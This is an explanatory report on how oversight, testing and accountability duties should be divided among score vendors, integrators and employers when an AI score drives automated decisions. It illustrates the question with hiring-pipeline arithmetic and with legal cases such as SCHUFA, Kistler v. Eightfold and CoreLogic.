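# Where oversight obligations should sit when one AI model scores and another acts

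## How a score becomes an action, and who controls each step

Many organisations now use one AI model (the scoring model) to assess a person or a case and a separate AI system (the acting agent) to act on the assessment. The scoring model gives a job applicant a match score, a borrower a default risk or a social media post a flag. The acting agent then rejects the applicant, refuses the loan or takes down the post, sometimes without anyone reviewing the case first. The two systems often come from different companies, which can lead to disputes about oversight obligations, meaning the duties to test, document, monitor, intervene in or answer for an AI system.

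Engineers call this general arrangement a compound AI system. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, defined it as a system that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, search tools or other outside software, in contrast to a single statistical model. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, count the design that connects the parts as a separate ingredient, alongside the language models and the other components. This is useful here because the instruction that turns a score into a rejection may sit in that design rather than in either model. The word "pipeline" is slightly broader than the engineers' term and means the whole chain from input through scoring model and acting agent to the effect on someone, including the settings and any human checks on the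 way.

### One hiring pipeline and its parties

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications for its graduate scheme. That scale is realistic. In its *Key findings* on automated recruitment, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles.

Four organisations affect what happens to each applicant. A vendor supplies the scoring model, which returns a number between 0 and 1. An integrator, the company that joins components into a working pipeline, supplies an agent that sends rejections and books interviews. The agent runs on a general-purpose language model that the integrator rents from a developer, which may never have heard of the employer. The employer buys the combined system and sets the cutoff score.

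| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Job description, required skills | Criteria for the score | Employer, within the vendor's options | Employer and vendor |
| Scoring | Application and criteria | A score, p | Vendor | Vendor sees the model; integrator and employer see the score |
| Score-to-action rule | Score and cutoff | "Advance" or "reject" | Employer, through the integrator's settings | Employer and integrator |
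| Human check, if any | Dashboard of scores and proposed actions | Approval or override | Employer | Employer |
| Action | The decision, the application, the integrator's instructions | Rejection email or interview booking | Integrator, with the developer in control of the underlying model | Integrator sees the logs; the applicant sees the message |

In real products, employers can shape how the scoring model behaves. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives the best view of a working pipeline, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, scored all of them based on how applicants played a set of online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a separate classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in pymetrics' own database. Employers shaped the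 model mainly by choosing those employees. The hiring software company Workable gives employers more direct control. They can add or rewrite the criteria behind a score, and failing a criterion marked "must have" counts more heavily against a candidate.

The vendor also does not always own the model that does the scoring. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms in January and February 2026. One of them, Talenteria, states on its website that it uses OpenAI's ChatGPT for initial screening and assessment, among other things, and the investigators could not establish how much of the scoring was Talenteria's own. A general-purpose model can therefore underlie both the score and the agent. The investigators also submitted identical CVs to identical job listings and got different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough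 to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

Talenteria's reply, which Privacy International (2026) published as an annex, made two points that recur throughout the debate. First, the company said it had since updated its AI models and scoring logic, so the test results might no longer describe the product. Such updates can also make an employer's own testing out of date, even if the employer changes nothing. Second, Talenteria said it did not intend the product to be the sole basis for rejecting anyone and that employers remained responsible for their decisions. This disclaimer has no effect on which features customers switch on.

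The employer, the vendor or both can set the cutoff. Testlify, which sells candidate tests, lets employers automatically reject everyone below a threshold they choose, and its worked example uses 70%. The vendor pymetrics split scores at 0.5 into "recommend" and "do not recommend", though some clients preferred a red, yellow and green display and others preferred five tiers. Workday's *Concept: HiredScore Grades* describes a product that gives each candidate a letter from A to D, so an employer that rejects every D is using a cutoff that Workday set.

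The degree of automation at the action step is a setting. Workable's agent disqualifies a candidate who fails a "disqualifier" criterion only if the employer has turned that action on. The agent in Employment Hero's *Recruitment Add-on* automatically moves strong candidates forward, writes to promising ones who lack a required item, and flags others for a person to review. Such an agent may have the CV and its own instructions to work from as well as the score, so its reliance on the score (how closely its actions track it) should be measured rather than assumed.

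Human review is the step most likely to exist in policy but not in practice. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that low scorers were in effect rejected automatically, although most employers the regulator spoke to believed their tools only supported decisions. In one case study, managers had been trained to review every score, but they concentrated on "green" candidates and glanced at "red" ones before rejecting them. The regulator classed those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also noted that many suppliers had not designed or marketed their scores for making decisions, and cited a survey of 1,000 UK hiring professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely. The volume of applications explains much of this. Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues considered it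 infeasible to review them all manually.

### Where to put the cutoff

If the score is a probability, there is a standard answer to where the cutoff should go. Let p be the probability that an applicant is qualified. Advancing the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs c_FP, the cost of a false positive: here, an interview spent on someone who cannot do the job. Rejecting the applicant is a mistake with probability p and costs c_FN, the cost of a false negative: a qualified person turned away. Advancing is the cheaper bet when (1 − p) × c_FP is no more than p × c_FN, which rearranges to a score-to-action rule:

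**advance if p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)**

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula for the cutoff, which also accounts for the costs of correct decisions. With costs of 1 for a wrong advance and 4 for a wrong rejection, the cutoff is 1/5, or 0.2. It is 0.5 when the two costs are equal and 0.8 when they are reversed.

A cutoff of 0.2 means interviewing many people who are probably unqualified, which is reasonable when missing a qualified applicant is much worse than holding an unnecessary interview. Elkan similarly observed that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

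The formula does not specify whose costs to include. An employer will tend to enter its own, weighing recruiter hours against a missed hire. The applicant's cost from a wrongful rejection is left out unless someone adds it, which would raise c_FN and lower the cutoff.

The rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that among all the people who receive a score of s, a share s are qualified. In symbols, with Y for the true outcome and f(X) for the score, P(Y = qualified | f(X) = s) = s for every s. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where rain should follow on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of it. Checking calibration takes a long run of forecasts, because one dry day can't show whether the forecasts are calibrated. In a set of 123 forecasts published in 1920, for example, rain followed 8 of the 15 (53%) that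 had put its chance at 40 to 49%, so those forecasts were somewhat low.

Calibration allows a buyer to use a model it cannot inspect. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the cutoff above is the best available strategy for a decision-maker who has only a calibrated score. The guarantee doesn't hold if the score is uncalibrated. Suppose that 30% of the applicants who score 0.15 are qualified, and that an employer assigns a cost of 1 to interviewing an unqualified applicant and 4 to rejecting a qualified one. With a cutoff of 0.2, the employer rejects all of these applicants, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 each. Interviewing them would have had an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 each, so the miscalibrated score led the employer to make the wrong choice by its own measure of costs.

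A vendor cannot certify calibration once and for all, because calibration depends on the applicant pool as well as the model. Elkan worked out how to adjust a probability when only the share of qualified people changes. If the vendor calibrated its scores on a pool in which half the people were qualified, but only a fifth of the employer's applicants are, then a vendor score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.2. An employer that wants to interview anyone with at least a 20% chance of being qualified would therefore need to set its cutoff at 0.5 on the vendor's scale. If it set the cutoff at 0.2, it would interview people whose chance of being qualified is as low as about 6%.

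Many scores on the market are not meant as probabilities. A 70% result on a skills test does not mean a 70% chance of being able to do the job, and a grade of B is not even a number. The pymetrics classifiers learned to distinguish current employees from random profiles, not to estimate an applicant's chance of doing well, so their 0.5 cutoff can't automatically be read as a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. When a model ranks people correctly but gets the probabilities wrong, Elkan advised finding the cutoff empirically. This is hard in hiring because employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

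### Same model, different harm

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants are qualified. At a loose cutoff, the scoring model passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. At a strict cutoff, it passes 50% and 5%.

| | Loose cutoff | Strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who advance | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 400 | 1,000 |
| Unqualified applicants who advance | 1,600 | 400 |
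| Interviews to hold | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| Total cost if a wrong rejection costs 4 and a wrong advance 1 | 3,200 | 4,400 |
| Total cost if each error costs 1 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The vendor has changed nothing between the two columns, but the strict cutoff rejects an additional 600 qualified people. Which cutoff is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, and the two are equally good when a wrong rejection is twice as bad as a wrong advance. An employer with 100 places to fill may pick the strict cutoff without making that comparison, because it has room for 1,400 interviews but not 3,200.

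The number of wrongful rejections is N × q × (1 − h), where N is the number of applicants, q the share who are qualified, and h the share of qualified applicants who pass at the chosen cutoff. The employer knows N and the cutoff. The vendor can estimate h for any cutoff, but only on its own test data and only if someone tells it which cutoff to use. Nobody knows q precisely. If 4,000 applicants were qualified instead of 2,000, the number wrongly rejected at the strict cutoff would double to 2,000. If the agent sometimes departs from the rule, h no longer matches the share of qualified applicants who actually pass, and the evidence of those departures is in the integrator's logs. Neither the vendor nor the employer can calculate the harm from its own information alone.

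The vendor's position is even harder when employers share a model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company. A single vendor test would have to cover employers with different applicants and, where they use the output differently, different effective cutoffs.

The same structure turns up well beyond hiring:

- **Credit.** A default score feeds a rule for granting or refusing loans, and getting the costs right is difficult even for specialists. Elkan showed that the cost table supplied with a well-known research dataset on German borrowers was incoherent, because it measured gains and losses from different baselines.
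- **Card payments.** A fraud score triggers a refusal, and since approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, the right cutoff moves with every transaction.
- **Content moderation.** Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a moderation service whose positive result sends a post to sanctioning systems, while a negative one lets it go out for wide distribution.

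### Three questions that often get mixed up

People arguing about who should oversee a pipeline tend to conflate three questions: what to test, who must monitor the system and intervene, and who is accountable for harm. Answering one does not answer the others.

A pipeline can be tested by component evaluation, which tests one part on its own, or by end-to-end evaluation, which tests the assembled pipeline by its effects. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) represents a compound system as a graph. Each node takes an input, applies an operation with its own parameters and passes on an output. Each connection between nodes switches on or off depending on the input and on what earlier nodes produced. The paper's performance measure applies to the output of the whole system. In the hiring pipeline, the scoring model is one node, the agent is another, and the cutoff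 is a condition on the path between them. A component evaluation of the scoring model might check whether a score of 0.7 means 70%, but even a perfect result would leave the cutoff untested. An end-to-end evaluation would record which applicants got interviews and which qualified ones did not.

People can also disagree about which kind of test they have run. As Neumann and Singh point out, one company's component may be another company's whole application. A vendor that has tested its product from the first assessment game to the final recommendation has done what it considers an end-to-end evaluation, but to the employer this is a test of one component.

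The result of a bias test can also depend on the unit of analysis. US guidelines call for scrutiny of a hiring process when one group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the most-selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all its clients, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. Bommasani and colleagues examined the same recommendations separately for each position and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. A duty "to test for bias" that does not specify the unit of analysis would let a vendor choose the pooled figure.

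A party's ability to monitor and intervene depends more on access than on expertise. Neumann and Singh observe that each party can generally see and control only what it manages itself. In the hiring example, the integrator could halt the agent at once but might not know that the scores had shifted after a model update. The vendor would know about the update but could not stop any rejection emails. The employer can raise the cutoff or switch off automatic rejection, but it relies on someone else to tell it when there is a reason to.

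Answering for harm can mean paying compensation, explaining a decision to the person it affected, or reporting a failure to a regulator. In its reply, Talenteria assigned responsibility for harm to employers. It did not say who should have checked beforehand that two identical CVs get the same score, and an employer with no access to the model would struggle to find out why they do not.

There are four main positions on where oversight duties belong. One puts them on the supplier of the score, because a fault there reaches every customer at once. Another puts them on whoever acts, because a score harms nobody until somebody uses it. A third would require the whole pipeline to be tested as a unit and make one party answerable for all of it, regardless of the contracts between the companies. The fourth divides the duties among the companies according to what each contributed and could control.

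## The case for placing the duties on whoever supplies the score

Supporters of this position argue that the scoring model makes the assessment. In the hiring example, the agent compares the score with a cutoff and sends an email. If a qualified applicant who should have scored 0.45 scores 0.15, an employer with a cutoff of 0.2 will reject them while following its rule correctly. Unless the agent or a recruiter also reads the CV, nobody will have a reason to doubt the score.

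The vendor is also usually the only party that can fix a fault in the scoring model. Suppose the model marks down people who spent years caring for a relative. An employer that notices can lower its cutoff, but that lets in more applicants of every kind and still ranks carers below equally qualified people. The vendor can examine the inputs and training data, find the cause and retrain the model, and every customer then gets the fix.

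Vendors can also have enough data to detect gaps between groups that many employers can't. Suppose a model recommends 50% of one group and 40% of another, which puts the ratio exactly at the US four-fifths threshold. A tester needs nearly 400 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one job, whereas pymetrics had records of millions of applications. The vendor would still have to break its results down by position, because pooled figures can hide a gap, as they did at pymetrics.

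The argument is weaker when the vendor rents its model from someone else, as Talenteria appears to do for at least part of its screening. The vendor can't retrain that model, but it chose it and can test the scores it sells, change the instructions it gives the model or switch to another supplier. An employer that buys the finished product can do little of this.

### SCHUFA: a score as a decision

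The leading legal authority for this position is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders and other businesses information about people's creditworthiness. To estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, for example, it assigns them to a group of people with similar characteristics and looks at how that group behaved.

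A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its methods in broad terms, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors went into the calculation or how much weight each had. It also said that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the actual decisions. The US tenant-screening company CoreLogic made a similar argument about landlords.

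OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's calculation could itself be such a decision, even though a bank made the final one.

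The Court of Justice split the question into three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA produced the score automatically from personal data, so this was not in dispute.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** Here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

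The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in SCHUFA (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Treating the score as a decision closes the gap by giving her the right to demand an explanation from the company that has the information.

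The consequences for a scoring company go well beyond explanations, and many of them amount to oversight obligations for whoever runs the scoring model. Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A national law that authorises them must contain safeguards, which according to the judgment include appropriate statistical procedures, measures to minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects, and a right to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

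The judgment does not release the bank from its own duties. If it did, it would be hard to make the remedy work, because a person at SCHUFA can correct OQ's score but only the lender can reconsider her loan.

A harder problem is that SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its customers do. Genicot points out that the same score could count as a decision if one bank relies on it alone, but not if another treats it as one factor among many. The scoring company has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know which kind of bank will use the score.

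The "draws strongly" test is also hard to apply without the right evidence, because a bank can refuse most low scorers without relying heavily on the score. Suppose it refuses 95% of applicants with low scores but would have refused 90% of the same people on their income alone. The score then changed the outcome for only 5% of them. Measuring reliance properly requires testing how often the decision would change if only the score changed. The bank can run that test on its own system, but SCHUFA would need the bank's cooperation.

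### What followed the judgment

The Court of Justice considered the right to an explanation again in February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

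The same ruling limited the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had used. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosure in such cases. This strengthens the argument for placing duties on the supplier of the score, since a regulator can now examine a scoring method that the bank or phone operator has never seen.

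The outcome in Germany was less clear. The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, because the section regulated the use of probability scores, not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court, but noted that if the section was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis. In 2024 the German government proposed a replacement, section 37a, which would have set conditions for both producing and using scores and barred certain inputs, such as data from social networks. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early in 2025.

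In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. That would make it easier to automate refusals lawfully, but it would not settle whether the scoring company or its customer makes the decision, which was the issue in SCHUFA.

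### When everyone uses the same scorer

A bad score does more damage when many firms buy it. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, and each employer's system wrongly rejects half of all qualified applicants, as the strict cutoff did in the earlier example. If the five systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five use the same model, information and cutoff, the chance is 50%.

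| Out of 1,000 qualified people who apply to all five employers | Independent mistakes | One shared score and cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by any given employer | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly rejected by all five | 31 | 500 |

Each employer's own test would give the same result in both columns. Only someone who can follow applicants across employers would see the difference, and a vendor that scores people for all five is well placed to do so.

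Researchers call the use of one model by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", and use "outcome homogenisation" for the resulting tendency of the same people to fail everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures outcome homogenisation by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In the example above, this is 0.5 / 0.03125, or 16. In the paper's experiments on datasets used for fairness research, training different models on the same data reliably increased homogenisation, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. A test that only compares racial groups or sexes could therefore miss much of it. Building several systems on one shared general-purpose model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how the developers adapted the model.

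In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems across 11 datasets of text, images and speech. They found that all the available systems failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system improved, it did so mostly on inputs that another system already handled correctly. The size of the effect may not carry over to hiring decisions, which the study did not cover. The finding also complicates the case for placing duties on suppliers, because the systems came from different companies. If several vendors' models fail the same people, no single vendor can detect this from its own records, and a regulator or researcher would need data from all of them.

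Accuracy tests can miss the problem as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms that compete for the same candidates and choose between a shared algorithm and their own judgement. They proved that firms can make worse hires overall when all of them use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's judgement. When firms judge independently, one may still hire a candidate whom another underrates. A duty on the vendor to prevent this harm would therefore have to include a check across its customers.

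Some vendors are large enough that real applicants could plausibly meet the same scorer repeatedly, though how often this happens is unknown. Eightfold, a recruitment software company, claims that a third of the Fortune 500 uses its technology, according to TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. But a vendor may train separate models for its clients, as pymetrics did, so employers that share a vendor do not necessarily share a model.

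Credit reporting is a clearer example of one upstream fault reaching many decision-makers. In August 2026 a federal court in Georgia preliminarily approved a $100 million settlement over an alleged coding error, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The plaintiffs said the error changed some of the credit scores and related data that an agency sent to third parties between 17 March and 8 April 2022. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* identifies the agency as Equifax. The class has about four million members, so the fund comes to about $25 per person before legal fees and other costs. A check at Equifax could have protected all of them. The threat of liability evidently did not prevent the alleged error, and the settlement came more than four years later.

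### The American division of duties

The plaintiffs sued Equifax under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970 to regulate companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. The Act is a working example of strong duties on the supplier, because it makes a consumer reporting agency responsible for the report and gives the report's users separate duties, mostly about notice. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) and Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) describe who would hold these duties in hiring.

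| Stage | Reporting agency | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | Verify who wants it and why; obtain the employer's certification that it will follow the rules | Tell the applicant in a standalone disclosure and get authorisation |
| Preparing the report | Follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy | |
| Before a rejection based on it | | Send a pre-adverse-action notice and wait a reasonable period |
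| After the rejection | | Send a final notice with the information the Act requires |
| If the applicant disputes the report | Reinvestigate the disputed information | |

The two sets of duties depend on each other. The applicant learns from the employer's notice that a report exists and can then take an error to the agency, which can correct it for later users too. The employer doesn't have to work out how the agency made the mistake, but must pause before rejecting anyone. If a match score is a consumer report, an agent that sends a rejection moments after receiving a low score would therefore break the rules, even if the score was accurate.

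The dispute process does not always work. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a case in which a woman said her credit report kept showing a growing debt after her card issuer had credited the late fees and interest back to her. She accused three agencies of failing to reinvestigate properly, and a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case.

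Disputing an AI prediction would be harder still. A card issuer's records can show whether a debt exists, but no record shows whether an applicant deserved 2 out of 5 for "likelihood of success". The applicant could correct a wrong job title in the data behind the score, but to challenge the weight the model gave to a correct one, they would need something closer to the explanation required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

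### Kistler v. Eightfold

A pending US case will test whether these duties apply to AI hiring scores. Two California job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), alleges that the company collects information such as social media profiles, location data and internet activity, combines it with job applications, and scores applicants from 0 to 5. It names Microsoft, Morgan Stanley and Starbucks among the company's customers, and alleges that employers often discard lower-ranked applicants before anyone looks at their applications.

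The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its scores are consumer reports, so it broke the law by failing to obtain the employers' certifications and give applicants a way to review and correct the reports. They do not need to prove that the scores are biased or even wrong. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the plaintiffs accuse a hiring software vendor of discrimination. The Act also allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each person affected by a wilful violation, so the total could be large for a vendor that scores millions of people.

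The statutory definition of a consumer report covers information from an agency that bears on matters such as a person's character or personal characteristics, if someone uses it, or expects to use it, as even one factor in deciding eligibility for employment. That is a much lower threshold than "draws strongly" in SCHUFA. The definition also solves part of Genicot's timing problem, since a vendor that markets a score for hiring knows the expected use from the start. Genicot's Verfassungsblog article suggested the American Act as a possible model, because it requires agencies to disclose credit scores to consumers regardless of how anyone later uses them.

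Eightfold's main defence is that it makes software that employers build into their own HR systems for internal use, as it argued when it moved to dismiss the case in April 2026 (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources and says the platform runs on data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide. In its July brief, Eightfold called the Act "a lasting solution" to "a different problem", as quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

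The dispute about data sources could decide the case. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the Act, said in guidance that a company selling employment scores could fall under the Act if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, including its other customers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the statute did not change. ZwillGen suggests that courts may see a platform as an internal tool if most of its data comes from the employer or if it is integrated into the employer's decision-making. A ruling on those grounds would exempt some vendors whose scores determine who gets an interview, because the legal test would depend on where the data came from rather than how much the score mattered.

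Some precedent supports reading the Act narrowly. In 2015 a magistrate judge in the same federal district held that LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" feature did not produce consumer reports (Mintz, *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a* Consumer Report, 2015). TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the suit stretches developers' responsibility too far and that any extension should come from legislators rather than courts.

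Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when the law firm Epstein Becker Green published its review, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), around September. A ruling for the plaintiffs on the motion would let their claims continue but would not establish that their account of Eightfold's data collection is true.

### Uses the vendor did not foresee

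The main objection to placing the duties on the vendor is that it cannot test for every use of its score. As the hiring example showed, a customer can increase wrongful rejections just by raising the cutoff. A lender's credit score may also reach an insurer or employer that uses it to predict something else. It seems unfair to hold a vendor responsible for choices its customers made later, perhaps without telling it.

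Defenders of upstream duties reply that the vendor can decide which uses to allow. Before supplying scores, it could require each customer to declare the job, the expected applicants, the range of cutoffs and whether an agent will reject people without human review. The FCRA already places somewhat similar duties on consumer reporting agencies, which may supply reports only for purposes the law permits and must take reasonable steps to verify who their customers are and why they want the reports.

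The vendor could then test the model across the whole declared range. The following figures are invented, but they show why one test at one cutoff is not enough:

| Cutoff | Group A applicants who pass | Group B applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 18% | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 4% | 0.50 |

A vendor that tested only a cutoff of 0.4 would report that the model passes the four-fifths test, but an employer that then chose 0.6 would fail it. This is common when two groups' scores follow similar bell curves with slightly different averages, because the relative gap in selection rates grows as the cutoff rises. With the full table, the vendor could approve cutoffs up to 0.4 and refuse to support higher ones until it had investigated the gap.

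Limits on use need to be enforced, and a disclaimer like Talenteria's does not do that. A vendor that also supplies the rejection feature could disable it outside the approved range. A vendor that only sends scores to another company's agent would have to rely on contracts, audits and the threat of cutting off access, and it may be reluctant to threaten a paying customer.

Even if the vendor tests a range of cutoffs, the results, like calibration, depend on the applicant pool. The vendor can repeat the test for each employer's applicants, but it needs the employer to supply the data and report when the pool changes. If the integrator then updates its agent to give the score more weight, the vendor's original declaration form will be out of date, and the vendor won't know unless the integrator tells it.

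## The case for placing the duties on whoever acts

Supporters of placing the duties on whoever acts point out that an integrator knows immediately when its agent starts giving a score more weight, and that the employer can ask the integrator. They also argue that a score causes harm only when an organisation uses it to turn someone away, and that organisation has usually chosen the use, the cutoff and the safeguards. It also knows who the applicant is, and can review the application or stop using the score. In the earlier example, the employer's stricter cutoff wrongly rejected an additional 600 qualified people, although the vendor's model stayed the same.

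The agent is software, so "whoever acts" has to mean the organisation it acts for. In hiring, that is normally the employer, although the integrator built the agent and controls part of its behaviour.

### Regulating uses instead of models

In policy debates, this position usually appears as a call to regulate what people do with AI and leave the models alone. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, wrote: "Governments have long regulated technology based on how it's used, not how it's made." If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no special regime tells manufacturers how to make hammers. Perault added that rules on development burden startups more than large companies and don't change whether a fraudster who uses AI is liable for fraud. He was writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in such startups. The firm's *A Guide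 to Crafting a Liability Regime* also argues that regulating harm is more direct than regulating development.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar case in April 2024, arguing that the creator of a model, like the developer of a web browser, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wanted regulation to focus on applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

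The UK government has adopted much of this view. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in November 2025 that regulation of most AI, agents included, should apply "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In February 2026, he confirmed to MPs and peers his department's position that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", according to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a risky system before anyone used it, he pointed to the legal conditions on automated decision-making and said that many other regimes check compliance afterwards.

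In March 2026, the White House proposed barring US states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. However, existing legal doctrines may already make developers liable for some downstream uses, according to Lawfare.

The hammer analogy suits the developer of the general-purpose model underneath the agent much better than it suits the vendor of a hiring score. The vendor sells its product for one purpose and knows that customers will use it to decide whom to interview, so a rule on "applications" of the kind Howard wanted could easily cover it. Much of the models-versus-uses debate isn't about such products. For example, a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) to regulate large AI developers as companies leaves aside narrow systems that perform specific tasks.

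Regulating uses can also mean regulating more organisations. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* highlights this objection, which comes from people who generally favour light regulation. In the pymetrics case, a duty on the vendor would bind one company, while the same duty on its customers would bind 156. Even a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which starts with punishing harmful uses, also calls for a national standard on model transparency.

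To exempt the vendor of a score, supporters must also argue that the vendor does not cause the decision. A US appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 2026.

### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

The Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) concerned Mikhail Arroyo, who suffered a brain injury in a 2015 accident. In April 2016 his mother, Carmen Arroyo, asked to move to a two-bedroom flat in her Connecticut building so he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, ran his details through CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions.

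CrimSAFE filtered those records using criteria that WinnResidential had set. A landlord could choose the types of offence, whether to include charges as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It could also choose who saw the details, and WinnResidential had hidden them from on-site staff because it worried that leasing commissions would influence their decisions. The property manager saw only "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant, and turned Mikhail down without verifying this.

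The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Carmen Arroyo learned this in December 2016, eight months after the application, and then got the charge withdrawn. She filed a complaint against WinnResidential with Connecticut's human rights commission. In June 2017, ten days after the commission held a hearing, the company let Mikhail move in.

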